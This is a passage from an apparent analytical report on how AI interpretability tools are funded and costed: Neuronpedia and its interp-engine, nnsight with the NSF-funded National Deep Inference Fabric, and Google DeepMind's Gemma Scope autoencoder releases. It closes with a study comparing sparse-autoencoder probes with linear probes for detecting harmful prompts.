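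Small donations have not filled the gap either, as far as anyone can see. Decode's public donation page displays one donor, David Chanin.

Lin's stronger argument for support is that many groups need the same dashboards, and it is cheaper to make them once. A funder can check this by looking at who uses the site, without taking a view on the odds of an AI catastrophe. Lin also argues more generally that interpretability tools might make advanced AI safer, and that raising the chance of a good outcome by even 0.01% would save a great many lives in expectation. That argument would justify almost any budget for almost any safety project, so it doesn't help a funder choose between them.

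### What open code would rescue

The 2024 lapse had shown how much depended on one person's willingness to pay. On 31 March 2025, Decode reduced that dependence by publishing Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and three billion activations.

Lin gave a different reason for opening the code, which was to reduce the team's workload. Lin's team had to build whatever each collaboration with a research group added to the site, then check with the researchers that it was right. With open code, the researchers could write the technical part themselves and leave the interface and scaling to Decode. Preparing the release took about two months, during which the team put most major changes on hold. At the rate of the 2024 budget, two months of running Neuronpedia cost about $42,000, a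 significant expense for a project this size.

If Decode closed, another group could host a copy of the code and data under its own name, since the licence permits it. Storing five terabytes costs something like $100 a month at ordinary cloud prices. A searchable database needs a proper server and would cost more, but a university laboratory could probably afford to keep the finished dashboards readable.

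The live features are much more expensive. Clarke and colleagues budgeted $1.19 an hour in late 2024 for an A100, a common data-centre GPU. At that price, keeping one on all month so that visitors never have to wait for a model to load costs about $870. Neuronpedia's list of models had grown to about 40 by late 2026, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Llama's weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s. Neuronpedia may not keep every model loaded, but a rescuer who kept only ten A100s running at the same hourly price would still pay around $8,700 a month, with no income from users to offset it.

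A copy would also have a different address. Neuronpedia gives every dashboard its own link and encourages people to share lists of features and embed dashboards in other web pages. If the site went down, those links would break unless the new operator also took over the domain name, even if all the data survived.

Lin thought the biggest risk in the release was that the code might not be documented or organised well enough for other people to use, and expected Decode to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term. Automated tests for all of the site's services were still on the to-do list. Some of this has presumably improved since, but a successor would still be taking over a system that one engineer had designed and changed from week to week for its first year and a half.

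Keeping the copy current would be harder still. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, has seven posts between January and October 2026, nearly all announcing new methods or collaborations. In June, for instance, Neuronpedia added a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, across 37 models. The number of models on the site more than tripled between March 2025 and late 2026, while the published data grew only from over four terabytes to over five. Most of the growth was work on new kinds of analysis, and storage was a small part of it.

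### Why Decode built its own engine

Neuronpedia's live features need software that can run a model and expose its activations at the same time, but general tools do only one of these well. Hugging Face's Transformers library gives access to everything inside a model but is slow when many people use it at once. vLLM, an open-source program that companies use to serve language models, is fast because it processes many requests together and keeps only what it needs to produce the next word, which leaves out data that researchers want. Lin says standard vLLM exposes only the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

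In August 2026, Decode released interp-engine, which runs on vLLM by default and lets researchers read and change activations at all 34 of its hook points. Lin argued for building it on the grounds that researchers should be able to observe and steer the newest models about as fast as ordinary users can run them. Using one engine with standard hook points also means the site doesn't need special code for each model.

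Lin reports that the engine has over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight Chinese model. Lin also reports a recorded demonstration on the same model of Jacobian Lens, an Anthropic method for examining a model's internal state, in which the engine finished about seven times sooner and produced the same output.

The gap between 40 and seven probably arises because the two figures measure different things. Throughput is the number of words a machine produces for all users in a given time, while the demonstration timed a single answer. If a GPU costs $c$ an hour and produces $T$ words in that hour, each word costs $c/T$, so multiplying $T$ by 40 cuts the cost of a word to a fortieth. But that holds only while there are enough requests to keep the machine busy. When Neuronpedia has few visitors, the GPU sits idle at the same hourly cost, so the saving shrinks.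 The comparison is also generous, because Transformers was not designed for heavy traffic. A test against nnsight, which was running several of the site's models in January 2026, would have better shown what Decode gained by leaving it.

Decode used the extra speed to improve the service for users, for instance by allowing longer texts. It also published a tool that finds the smallest suitable GPU for a given model and set of hook points. That tool may be as useful as the extra speed to anyone who wants to host a private copy of Neuronpedia, because renting an oversized GPU wastes money every hour.

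The team built the engine with AI assistance that Lin calls "carefully directed and validated". When Neuronpedia became open source in March 2025, Lin showcased a small steering app that the coding agent Claude Code had assembled from the site's parts after a single prompt. Seventeen months later, AI had helped write the software behind the whole site. The organisation has one main engineer, who in 2024 described being "incredibly time-starved", so this help may have eased its labour shortage more than any of the later grants did.

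TransformerLens already maintained standard hook names for dozens of architectures, and Decode now maintains its own set. When a new architecture appears, two small teams have to work out where the same hooks belong. Sharing one engine would avoid this duplicated work. But Decode found bugs in other engines by comparing them with its own, and an error in a single shared engine could have gone unnoticed for a long time.

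Decode also has a stronger reason than most maintainers of free libraries to keep interp-engine working. If the engine fails on a new model, Neuronpedia can't offer that model, and Lin will hear about it from users the same day. This dependence is a weakness when money runs short, because the same grants now have to pay for both the website and the engine.

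## nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: a government award

nnsight ran several of Neuronpedia's models in early 2026, and the people who maintain it have university jobs, which neither Lin nor Meyer had. They work at Northeastern University in Boston, where the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is paying for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the service that runs nnsight experiments on large models. The NSF announced a grant of $9 million for the project in May 2024. Projects connected with Decode had received more than $500,000 from all their funders by late that year.

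### From a few lines of Python to a shared machine

In the experiment that turned "truth" into "lie", a researcher set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10. With nnsight, the researcher writes that change before the model runs, in a block of Python that begins `with model.trace(...)`, as though the activations already existed. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, nnsight first turns the block into an intervention graph, which records every operation and where its inputs come from.

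The model's own calculation is also a graph, made of values $V$ and operations $A$. The researcher's edit is a much smaller graph with values $V'$ and operations $A'$, and two sets of links join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the edit, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry the results back. In the example, a getter fetches the numbers entering one component of layer 16, the edit changes three of them, and a setter returns the full list so the layer can continue. The joined graph must not contain a loop. A researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. Doing so takes two runs, which nnsight can group together.

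If the researcher adds `remote=True`, the experiment goes to NDIF:

1. nnsight writes the graph in JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF's front-end server.
2. A router passes it to the machines that already hold the requested model. NDIF splits very large models into shards on different GPUs, and each shard receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the parameters.
3. The shards run the model together and carry out the researcher's operations at the right points.
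4. The first shard collects the results and stores them for the researcher's computer to download.

NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`, which reduces the amount of data transferred. Activations are large. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that makes about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a researcher who only wants the predicted next word needs almost none of it. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, runs the researcher's own code on the researcher's machine, so it has to send the activations to that machine and back.

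nnsight no longer works quite this way. By version 0.6.2, according to nnsight's documentation, the library captured the text of the block and ran it in a separate thread, which pauses at each request for an activation until the model has produced it. The code therefore has to ask for layers in order. If it asks for layer 5 and then layer 2, it fails, because layer 2 has already run. In exchange, researchers work with real numbers in ordinary Python and no longer with placeholders in a plan.

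This may have made it harder to share models safely. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had contrasted the graph with Anthropic's Garcon, which lets researchers run arbitrary code inside a model. Strangers can't safely share a model that way, so Garcon gives each user a separate copy. A graph built from known operations (nnsight covered 217 basic ones) is easier to check. Captured Python is closer to Garcon's approach, so NDIF presumably now needs another way to restrict what submitted code can do.

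### What sharing saves

Northeastern University, in *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, calls it "prohibitively expensive" for every scientist to run a separate copy of a large network. How much a shared copy saves depends on how often people use it. Suppose $n$ research groups need a model that fills $g$ GPUs at a price of $c$ an hour, and each group keeps it busy for a fraction $u$ of the time. The hourly costs are roughly

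$$\text{separate copies: } n\,g\,c \qquad\qquad \text{shared copies: } \lceil n u \rceil\, g\,c$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of copies. If 50 groups each use the model 1% of the time, one copy is enough and the cost falls to a fiftieth. A real service needs some spare capacity, because requests arrive in bunches. If the groups each use the model half the time, they need 25 copies and save only half. Sharing therefore suits short, occasional experiments. It does much less for a group that is collecting activations to train autoencoders, which can keep GPUs busy for days.

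Groups could also rent machines by the hour as needed. Clarke and colleagues budgeted $1.19 an hour for an A100 in late 2024. At that price, the 13 or so needed for a 530-billion-parameter model would cost about $15.50 an hour. A group could afford that for an afternoon, but it would also pay for the time the model takes to load, and someone would have to know how to split the model across several machines. NDIF removes both the charge for loading time and the need for that expertise.

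Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested whether nnsight itself slows experiments down. They ran two standard methods on a server with eight A100s, using batches of 32 examples. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to find which ones change the answer. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effects with less computation. The times are in seconds.

| Library | Activation patching, GPT-2 XL | Activation patching, Llama 3 70B | Attribution patching, GPT-2 XL | Attribution patching, Llama 3 70B |
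|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 0.092 | 2.282 | 0.196 | 5.074 |
| pyvene | 0.096 | 2.272 | 0.202 | 5.072 |
| TransformerLens | 0.114 | No result | 0.222 | No result |
| nnsight | 0.068 | 2.360 | 0.224 | 6.921 |

nnsight was the fastest at activation patching on the small model and about level with the others on the large one. At attribution patching on Llama 3 70B it took 36% longer than its rivals. TransformerLens has no result there because of a problem with using several GPUs at once. The paper concludes that the libraries are similar enough for researchers to choose on other grounds, which seems fair, although the figures date from 2024 and both nnsight and TransformerLens have since changed how they run models.

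The case for public money also rested on a survey. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the score of the largest open model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models were available. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. Small models are also easier to study, and a method is often easier to test on a network that others have already examined, so free access to large models would probably close only some of the gap.

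### $9 million, in instalments

The NSF is committing the announced $9 million in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, lists the award period as 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. The NSF obligated, or legally committed, $1,609,400 at the start. By 12 August 2025, less than a third of the way through the period, it had raised this to $6,191,643, about 69% of the total.

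That left about $2.8 million to come. If Northeastern spends the $9 million evenly over four years, it will use $187,500 a month, and the money committed by August 2025 will last until about the end of January 2027. Slow hiring in the first year would make it last longer. The record lists no later commitment, so it is unclear whether the NSF has added the rest. In the near term, that matters more for the project than the official end date.

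In 2025, while the award was running, the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. Nothing suggests that this affected NDIF. The award was still listed as ongoing when its record was last changed, in August 2025, and the service was still offering free access in 2026. The unpaid balance of $2.8 million is poor evidence of a cut, since one would expect such a balance on an award paid in instalments.

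The NSF's justification for the project may have helped to protect it. The NSF said that universities had no comparable way to see inside the largest models, and listed benefits for medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities, as well as training for students. The programme director, Eleni Miltsakaki, also connected NDIF with the Biden administration's executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But safety was only one of several reasons, and the scientific case didn't depend on the order. Philanthropic funders have mostly paid for the other tools to reduce risks from advanced AI, while the government paid for NDIF as scientific equipment, like a telescope or a gene database.

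### Computers on a separate budget

Northeastern doesn't have to buy GPUs with the $9 million because NDIF runs on machines at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, whose National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) operates Delta and DeltaAI under separate NSF awards. According to HigherGov's record, Northeastern planned no subawards, the usual way to pass part of a grant to another university.

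The separate awards for Delta and DeltaAI are larger than NDIF's. According to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, the NSF provided nearly $25 million for DeltaAI in 2023 and later added $4.9 million for each system. Researchers in many fields share both systems, so only a small part of this money should count as a cost of interpretability, and nobody has published how much.

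The first announcements named DeltaAI as NDIF's computer, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank NCSA staff for help with it. By mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* instead listed one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each, all in Delta. Delta's $4.9 million supplement probably paid for the H200 node. NCSA planned to spend that money on machines for models that need more than a terabyte of GPU memory, and eight H200s have about 1.13 terabytes.

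Those 32 GPUs limit which models the service can keep in memory at once. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on one of the A40 nodes, which have 192 gigabytes each. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters stored mostly at one byte each, takes about 670. The H200 node can hold either of these two, but not both at once. This probably explains why NDIF's home page labelled the two smaller Llamas "hot", meaning they stay loaded, and the two larger models "warm", meaning they are loaded when somebody requests them.

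This hardware would be expensive for an outside group to replace. Renting eight A100s, which are older and have less memory than H200s, would cost about $83,000 a year at $1.19 per GPU-hour. That is more than the $68,000 in documented upkeep grants for TransformerLens.

### Four staff jobs

NDIF lists nine people. Five are professors, including the director, David Bau, and the university would presumably pay most of their salaries even without the project. The other four have jobs created for the project: a principal software engineer (Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, who started nnsight), two research software engineers and a technical outreach manager.

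Nobody has published their pay. If each costs $200,000 a year including benefits and university overheads, which is only a guess, together they account for $800,000 of the award's average of $2.25 million a year. The rest would have to go to students, workshops, the professors' research time and further overheads. Meyer's 2023 stipend was about $8,300 a month, and the NSF award could pay more than 20 such stipends at once.

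That comparison makes the stipend look better than it should, since Meyer was maintaining a library, while Northeastern is also running a national service and a training programme. The number of staff matters at least as much as the money. When the maintainer of TransformerLens stepped back in February 2026, the library needed a successor from among its contributors, whereas if one of NDIF's engineers leaves, two others know the code. NDIF's outreach manager also does work such as organising workshops and dealing with new users, which Lin and Meyer had to fit around programming.

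nnsight had reached version 0.8.4 by 23 November 2026, so the staff are still releasing updates. A small example shows why a library like this needs them. The instructions for version 0.6.2 tell users to erase the output of GPT-2's first layer with `output[0][:] = 0`, because the layer returned its activations inside a larger package. By version 0.8.4 the layer returns them directly, and the instruction has become `output[:] = 0`. With a single prompt, the old line still has the right effect. With several prompts, it now erases the activations of the first one only, and the experiment runs to the end without any warning. nnsight exposes each model much as its original code defines it, so changes in that code can reach researchers directly, and someone has to notice them and update the instructions.

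The team doesn't seem to be growing. According to its *Get Involved* page, NDIF had no open positions in spring 2026 and expected to hire only student assistants and co-op students in future. It also welcomed unpaid contributors to the code. The remaining money may be tight, or the project may just have filled the posts it planned.

### Who paid before the award

nnsight is older than the NSF award. Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric*, part of an index of open-source software, dates the code for the NDIF server to 20 July 2023, more than nine months before the award began. The same index has a record of nnsight from October 2023 and shows that the library once belonged to Fiotto-Kaufman's personal account.

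Shortly before the award, the team's leader posted *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference* on PyTorch's developer forum, asking Meta, which makes the Llama models, for advice or code. The leader described the team as "small" and argued that a good remote service would encourage people to use Meta's largest models. The public thread contains no offer from Meta. According to a later post, the NSF had just funded a service based on nnsight, and the team would hire engineers.

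Somebody paid for the work in between, and the obvious candidate is Open Philanthropy, which had supported Bau's laboratory since 2022.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | An unstated share of $14,459,002 | One of more than 20 recipients working on deep learning and AI alignment |
| November 2022 | $562,128 | Two years of Bau's research on interpreting language models |
| September 2023 | $116,072 | A postdoctoral position for Sam Marks |
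| 2024 | $1,095,017 | Two more years of Bau's research |

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* doesn't give Bau's share of the first grant. The other grants total about $1.77 million, or a fifth of the NSF award. The November 2022 grant matters most here because its two years include the whole period in which the team was building nnsight without federal money. The 2024 grant renewed that support. The notices for these two grants don't mention software. The 2023 grant, in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, is for one person's research.

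The acknowledgements in the nnsight paper are more specific, because they identify the supported authors by their initials. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit the NSF with supporting nnsight and NDIF as a whole, and Open Philanthropy with supporting Eric Todd, Koyena Pal, Sam Marks, Arnab Sen Sharma, Nikhil Prakash and Bau. Manifund regrants supported Can Rager, and a postdoctoral fellowship supported Aaron Mueller. The joint first authors, Fiotto-Kaufman and Alexander Loftus, are not among the people Open Philanthropy supported.

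Open Philanthropy probably paid for some of the work around nnsight, including part of Bau's time and that of several researchers who helped with the paper. There is no good evidence that it paid the main developer, Fiotto-Kaufman. The acknowledgements could have left out earlier support, but a team careful enough to list initials would probably have included it. His pay before May 2024 may have come from the university or from Bau's other research funds.

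On a more generous reading, philanthropy deserves some credit for the federal money too. Open Philanthropy had helped sustain the team's laboratory with at least $678,000, and by the time the NSF funded the team, it had a working library and users, which made it a safer choice than a proposal alone. But Bau's group had already published well-known work on how language models store facts and might well have found other support, so the effect of the charitable money is hard to judge. It seems to have helped create the conditions for nnsight, and the government paid to turn the library into a service.

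Neuronpedia, a site funded mostly by charities, in turn ran models on nnsight, software maintained with federal money. Circuit-tracer, a library for tracing how features affect one another, can also use nnsight.

### How much researchers use it

On its home page in mid-2026, NDIF reported more than 110 published papers and over 1,200 members of its Discord forum. But its list of research that uses the service has 32 papers. The higher paper count covers both NDIF and nnsight, so many of those papers may have used the free library on the authors' own machines. The shorter list may also be incomplete, since NDIF relies on researchers to email when they publish.

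If most published work needs only the library, then a few engineers' salaries produced much of the award's benefit, and the shared GPUs were less important than the project's name suggests. Papers take time to appear, though, and counting them misses students who used the service in a workshop. NDIF runs its training programme with a network of 63 universities and colleges, and it has added Workbench, a website where people can run experiments without writing code.

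A fixed list of hosted models goes out of date quickly. The four on NDIF's home page in mid-2026 were Llama 3.1 models from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. About two months later, Decode was demonstrating its engine on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. NDIF deals with this by loading other models when researchers ask for them. On an earlier home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, it also offered to load checkpoints, which are copies that developers save partway through training. The page's examples included an image generator.

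Loading models on demand gives up part of what makes NDIF cheap. The first person to request an unusual model has to wait for it to load, which may push another model out of memory. If every group wants a different model, the service becomes ordinary rented computing with a better interface. It works best when many people study the same few models, which also makes it easiest for them to check each other's results.

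Model size is a firmer limit. NDIF's largest node has 1.13 terabytes of memory, so it can't hold a model with much more than 550 billion parameters at two bytes each. To run a larger one, NDIF has to spread the model over several nodes or store the parameters less precisely. The NSF wanted NDIF to provide access to the largest open models, but those keep growing, and the hardware stays the same until someone pays to replace it.

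NDIF also limits access to users with an American affiliation or collaborator. They log in through CILogin, which lets researchers sign in with their university accounts. However, NDIF's *Get Started* describes all models as "open for public use", so the rule may be looser in practice. Researchers without an American affiliation or collaborator can still run their own copy of the NDIF server, because the code is MIT-licensed, but they would have to supply the GPUs.

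### After April 2028

Neither the NSF nor Northeastern has announced funding for NDIF beyond 30 April 2028. HigherGov's record shows no contribution from outside the federal government, and NDIF doesn't charge users. The NSF could extend or renew the award, as it sometimes does with research infrastructure. NDIF tells researchers that reporting their publications helps it track its impact and supports its continued work, which suggests that the team expects to have to justify its funding again.

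Delta and DeltaAI have their own funding, so their GPUs would stay on if the NDIF award ended, but the project would lose the people who keep the shared models running on them. NCSA could give the machines to other projects, and each research group would go back to applying for its own computing time and loading its own copies of the models. nnsight would still work on any computer, but someone would have to keep it compatible with new models, which would put it in much the same position as TransformerLens.

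Philanthropic funders would struggle to replace the whole award. Open Philanthropy's largest known grant to Bau's laboratory averages about $550,000 a year, a quarter of the NSF award's annual average, and it was for research. That amount could probably pay two or three engineers to maintain nnsight if someone else supplied the computers.

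## Gemma Scope: releases paid for by Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has twice used its own engineers and computers to train a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma language models and give it away. It released Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, on 31 July 2024 and Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, on 19 December 2025. The acknowledgements in both technical papers list many people but no outside funder, so the company almost certainly paid for the training, though it left some of the later work to others.

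### What the company gave away

For the first release, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of the Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters and three layers of the model with 27 billion. In each layer of the two smaller models, they trained autoencoders on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and the residual stream. Most earlier autoencoders for models of this size had covered a single layer. That is enough to find a feature and steer with it, but following a calculation through the model requires every layer.

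The team also trained versions that allow more or fewer active features, because the best trade-off depends on the experiment. Google published more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting each version separately. They are licensed under CC BY 4.0, which requires only that users give credit, whereas Gemma 2 has Google's own custom licence.

The second release is much larger. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists four autoencoders for each of the three places in every layer, for five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base version and a version tuned for chat. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, which makes about 4,500 autoencoders across both versions, not counting transcoders. For the chat versions, the team trained the base autoencoders further on Gemma's answers to prompts from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two free public datasets made by people outside the company.

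| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully covered models | Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Chat versions | Three layers of one model | Every layer of all five sizes |
| Transcoders | One set, for the smallest model | Every layer of every model |
| Multi-layer models | None | Some for every size |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
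| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | More than a trillion |
| Computing | About 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B | Not published |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 |

### Why multi-layer models cost more

A model can spread one concept over several layers. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer find the same concept repeatedly, which makes calculations harder to trace. A cross-layer transcoder avoids some of this repetition. Each of its features reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

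The drawback is the number of parameters. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, its activations are lists of $d$ numbers, and the researchers want $N$ features per layer. An ordinary transcoder needs $Nd$ parameters to read and another $Nd$ to write. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in the first layer needs $L$ sets of writing parameters, one in the second layer needs $L-1$, and so on:

$$\text{separate: } 2LNd \qquad\qquad \text{cross-layer: } LNd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}Nd$$

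The second total is $(L+3)/4$ times the first. That factor is about seven for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which has 26 layers. It would be about 16 for the largest model, which has 62 layers and also a larger $d$. Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. It also provided crosscoders, which do a similar job for activations, for every size, but limited them to four layers, where the factor is only 1.75.

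Without optimization, computation would grow just as quickly. Only 50 to 150 features are active at a time, so the programmers had the hardware skip the rest, which made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Inactive features' parameters still take up memory, so the team split the parameters across many chips. The team also saved training time by assembling each multi-layer model from finished single-layer ones and leaving out features that duplicated an earlier layer's. A university group could copy the programming techniques, but it would still need enough chips to hold the parameters.

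### What the first release probably cost

Google DeepMind has not said how much Gemma Scope cost. The dollar figures below are an independent estimate, based on assumed rental prices and accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Training a neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the nine-billion-parameter model on eight trillion tokens. The announcement by Lieberum and colleagues puts Gemma Scope at about 15% of that model's training compute, leaving out the work of a larger model that helped to teach it. With the model's more exact size of 9.2 billion parameters, this gives

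$$6 \times (9.2\times10^{9}) \times (8\times10^{12}) \times 0.15 \approx 6.6\times10^{22} \text{ operations.}$$

The team's other comparison, more than a fifth of the compute for GPT-3, gives nearly the same figure. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its training compute is $6.3\times10^{22}$ floating-point operations.

An H100, the standard data-centre GPU of 2024, can do about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so the job would take one of them 46,000 hours. At $3 an hour that costs about $138,000, and a price between $2 and $4 would put it between $92,000 and $184,000. The $1.19 an hour that Clarke and colleagues budgeted for an A100 gives a similar answer, about $165,000, since an A100 is roughly a third as fast. Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision, which could halve an H100's speed and double the bill.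 (Google actually used its own chips, called TPUs.)

At public prices, storing all twenty pebibytes for one month would cost around $420,000, three times as much as all the computing. This assumes an ordinary cloud price of two cents per gibibyte per month for about 21 million gibibytes.

Google itself probably spent more on computing than on storage. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, which is badly wrong at public prices. The 100 tebibytes from one location in the nine-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $700 to store for ten days. Generating them again means running the model once over eight billion tokens, which takes about 100 hours on an H100 and costs $300. For the calculation to hold, Google's storage must have cost about a twentieth of the public price or less, which is plausible for a company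 that buys hard drives in very large quantities. At a twentieth, storing all 20 pebibytes would cost $21,000 a month, and computing would cost more than storage unless the team kept everything for more than half a year.

Salaries may have exceeded both. The paper has ten authors, and if they spent an average of three months each on the project, at a full cost of $400,000 a year, their time would have cost $1 million. That is a guess, but even half that amount would exceed the cost of the computing. At public prices, all three together come to about $1.5 million, which is more than 20 times the documented upkeep grants for TransformerLens and a sixth of the NSF award for NDIF.

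A large funder could have afforded that, but could not have bought some of what Google contributed. The team trained the autoencoders on text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data, which Google keeps private. The team also had a working internal codebase for running interpretability experiments on Google's chips, and colleagues who had built the models.

The second release would have been harder to fund from outside Google DeepMind. Storing the 110 petabytes that the company reports would cost about $2 million a month at public prices, or perhaps $100,000 at the discount estimated above. If training used about as much computing per parameter as before, the computing cost between slightly more and five times as much as it did for the first release. The range is wide because the only published figure for the first release's parameters is "hundreds of billions".

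### The dashboards it left to others

Most people needed dashboards and labels to make sense of Gemma Scope's features. Google gave the job of making them to Decode Research, which asked a charity platform for the money.

In its Manifund application, Decode planned to make 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, each with an automatic explanation. The team had already made about a fifth of them. It expected to spend the whole grant on computing and none on its own time. Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, had suggested that Decode apply and expected to fund at least part of the grant from his regranting budget.

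The parties had agreed on the amount in advance, according to the application, which doesn't include the figure. Austin Chen, who also supported the grant, called the write-up "a bit sparse" and asked Decode to post a link to the finished data. Johnny Lin apologised and said the team had been unsure how much Google DeepMind would want it to reveal.

The outcome is also unclear. Manifund's record of Nanda's donations includes the later $6,800 for SAELens and other Decode projects, but nothing under the dashboard project's name. Another donor may have paid, Nanda may have found the money elsewhere, or the application may have lapsed. Most of the dashboards seem to exist. The data Decode published in March 2025 included more than 50 million explanations, and Gemma Scope was by far the largest collection anyone had announced for the site.

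The likely cost depends mostly on which model wrote the explanations. If each of the remaining 32 million took 1,000 tokens of input, the job needed 32 billion tokens. A small commercial model in late 2024 cost about 15 cents per million tokens, which makes roughly $5,000. A stronger one at $2.50 per million would have brought the total to $80,000. Running the autoencoders to collect the examples would have added to either figure.

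Even the higher number is small beside the cost of the release, so it is odd that charitable money was used at all. One explanation is that a research team inside a large company can often get computing time more easily than a contract to pay an outside organisation, whereas Nanda could approve a regrant in days. If so, the grant was good value for the field, because $80,000 or less made more than a million dollars' worth of weights usable by people who don't write code. But charitable money also paid to finish a Google product, on the recommendation of the Google employee in charge of it. As with TransformerLens, Nanda had no evident financial gain, but this time the beneficiary was Google, which could easily have paid for the work itself.

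Decode did the same work for the second release. A notice on Neuronpedia's demo page for Google DeepMind's new suite gave an expected completion date of 26 January 2026. Google DeepMind thanked Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges for the dashboards, teaching materials and displays of the new transcoders. No public grant covers this work, and neither Google DeepMind nor Decode has said whether Google paid for it.

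### Why Google released it

Lieberum and colleagues say they released the autoencoders because training a full set was too expensive for most researchers outside industry, and because earlier work on larger models had often used private ones. They hoped free weights would let others attempt more ambitious safety research, and they included a list of open problems to start from.

Their second aim, according to the announcement, was to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Google launched the autoencoders as part of the product line. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a post on Google's developer blog whose authors include a product manager, presented three additions to the Gemma 2 family on the same day, starting with a new two-billion-parameter model.

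These aims are compatible. If more researchers study Gemma, the field gets better tools and Google gets free research on its own models, along with some goodwill and a pool of job candidates who already know those models. The commercial aim helps explain what Google chose to pay for. Autoencoders trained on Gemma are useful only to people who study Gemma, while money for TransformerLens or SAELens would have helped researchers study Llama and Qwen just as much as Gemma.

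The release has led to some of the research it was meant to support. Google DeepMind credits the first suite with enabling work on hallucinations and on finding secret knowledge in a model. Both lists of open problems include the question of what fine-tuning does to a model's internals, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study it.

### The team loses confidence in the method

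In March 2025, eight months after the first release, the same team said it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether the method helped with the practical task of recognising when a user wants to do harm.

They compared it with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. A probe multiplies each number in the activations $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The alternative did the same with the autoencoder's features $f(x)$, but could use only a few of them:

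$$s_{\text{probe}} = w^\top x + b \qquad\qquad s_{\text{SAE}} = v^\top f(x) + c, \quad \|v\|_0 \le k$$

The limit $k$ was the reason to expect an advantage. A probe with thousands of weights can learn coincidences in the training data, such as punctuation that the harmful examples share. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be more likely to detect harmful intent itself, and so should work better on prompts unlike its training data.

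To test this, the team trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts and then tried them on 3,850 from other sources. The second set included new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into answering harmful requests, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat a passage in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect on both groups. A single feature could not separate the training examples, but about 20 together could. Those features also worked on new prompts from the same sources, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where they were expected to have an advantage. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost some of the information the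 task needed.

Autoencoder features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, and the team removed those differences before the comparison. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since a probe trained on the uncleaned data might have learned the formatting instead of the harmfulness. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such flaws about as well. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so the second is not wholly independent support.

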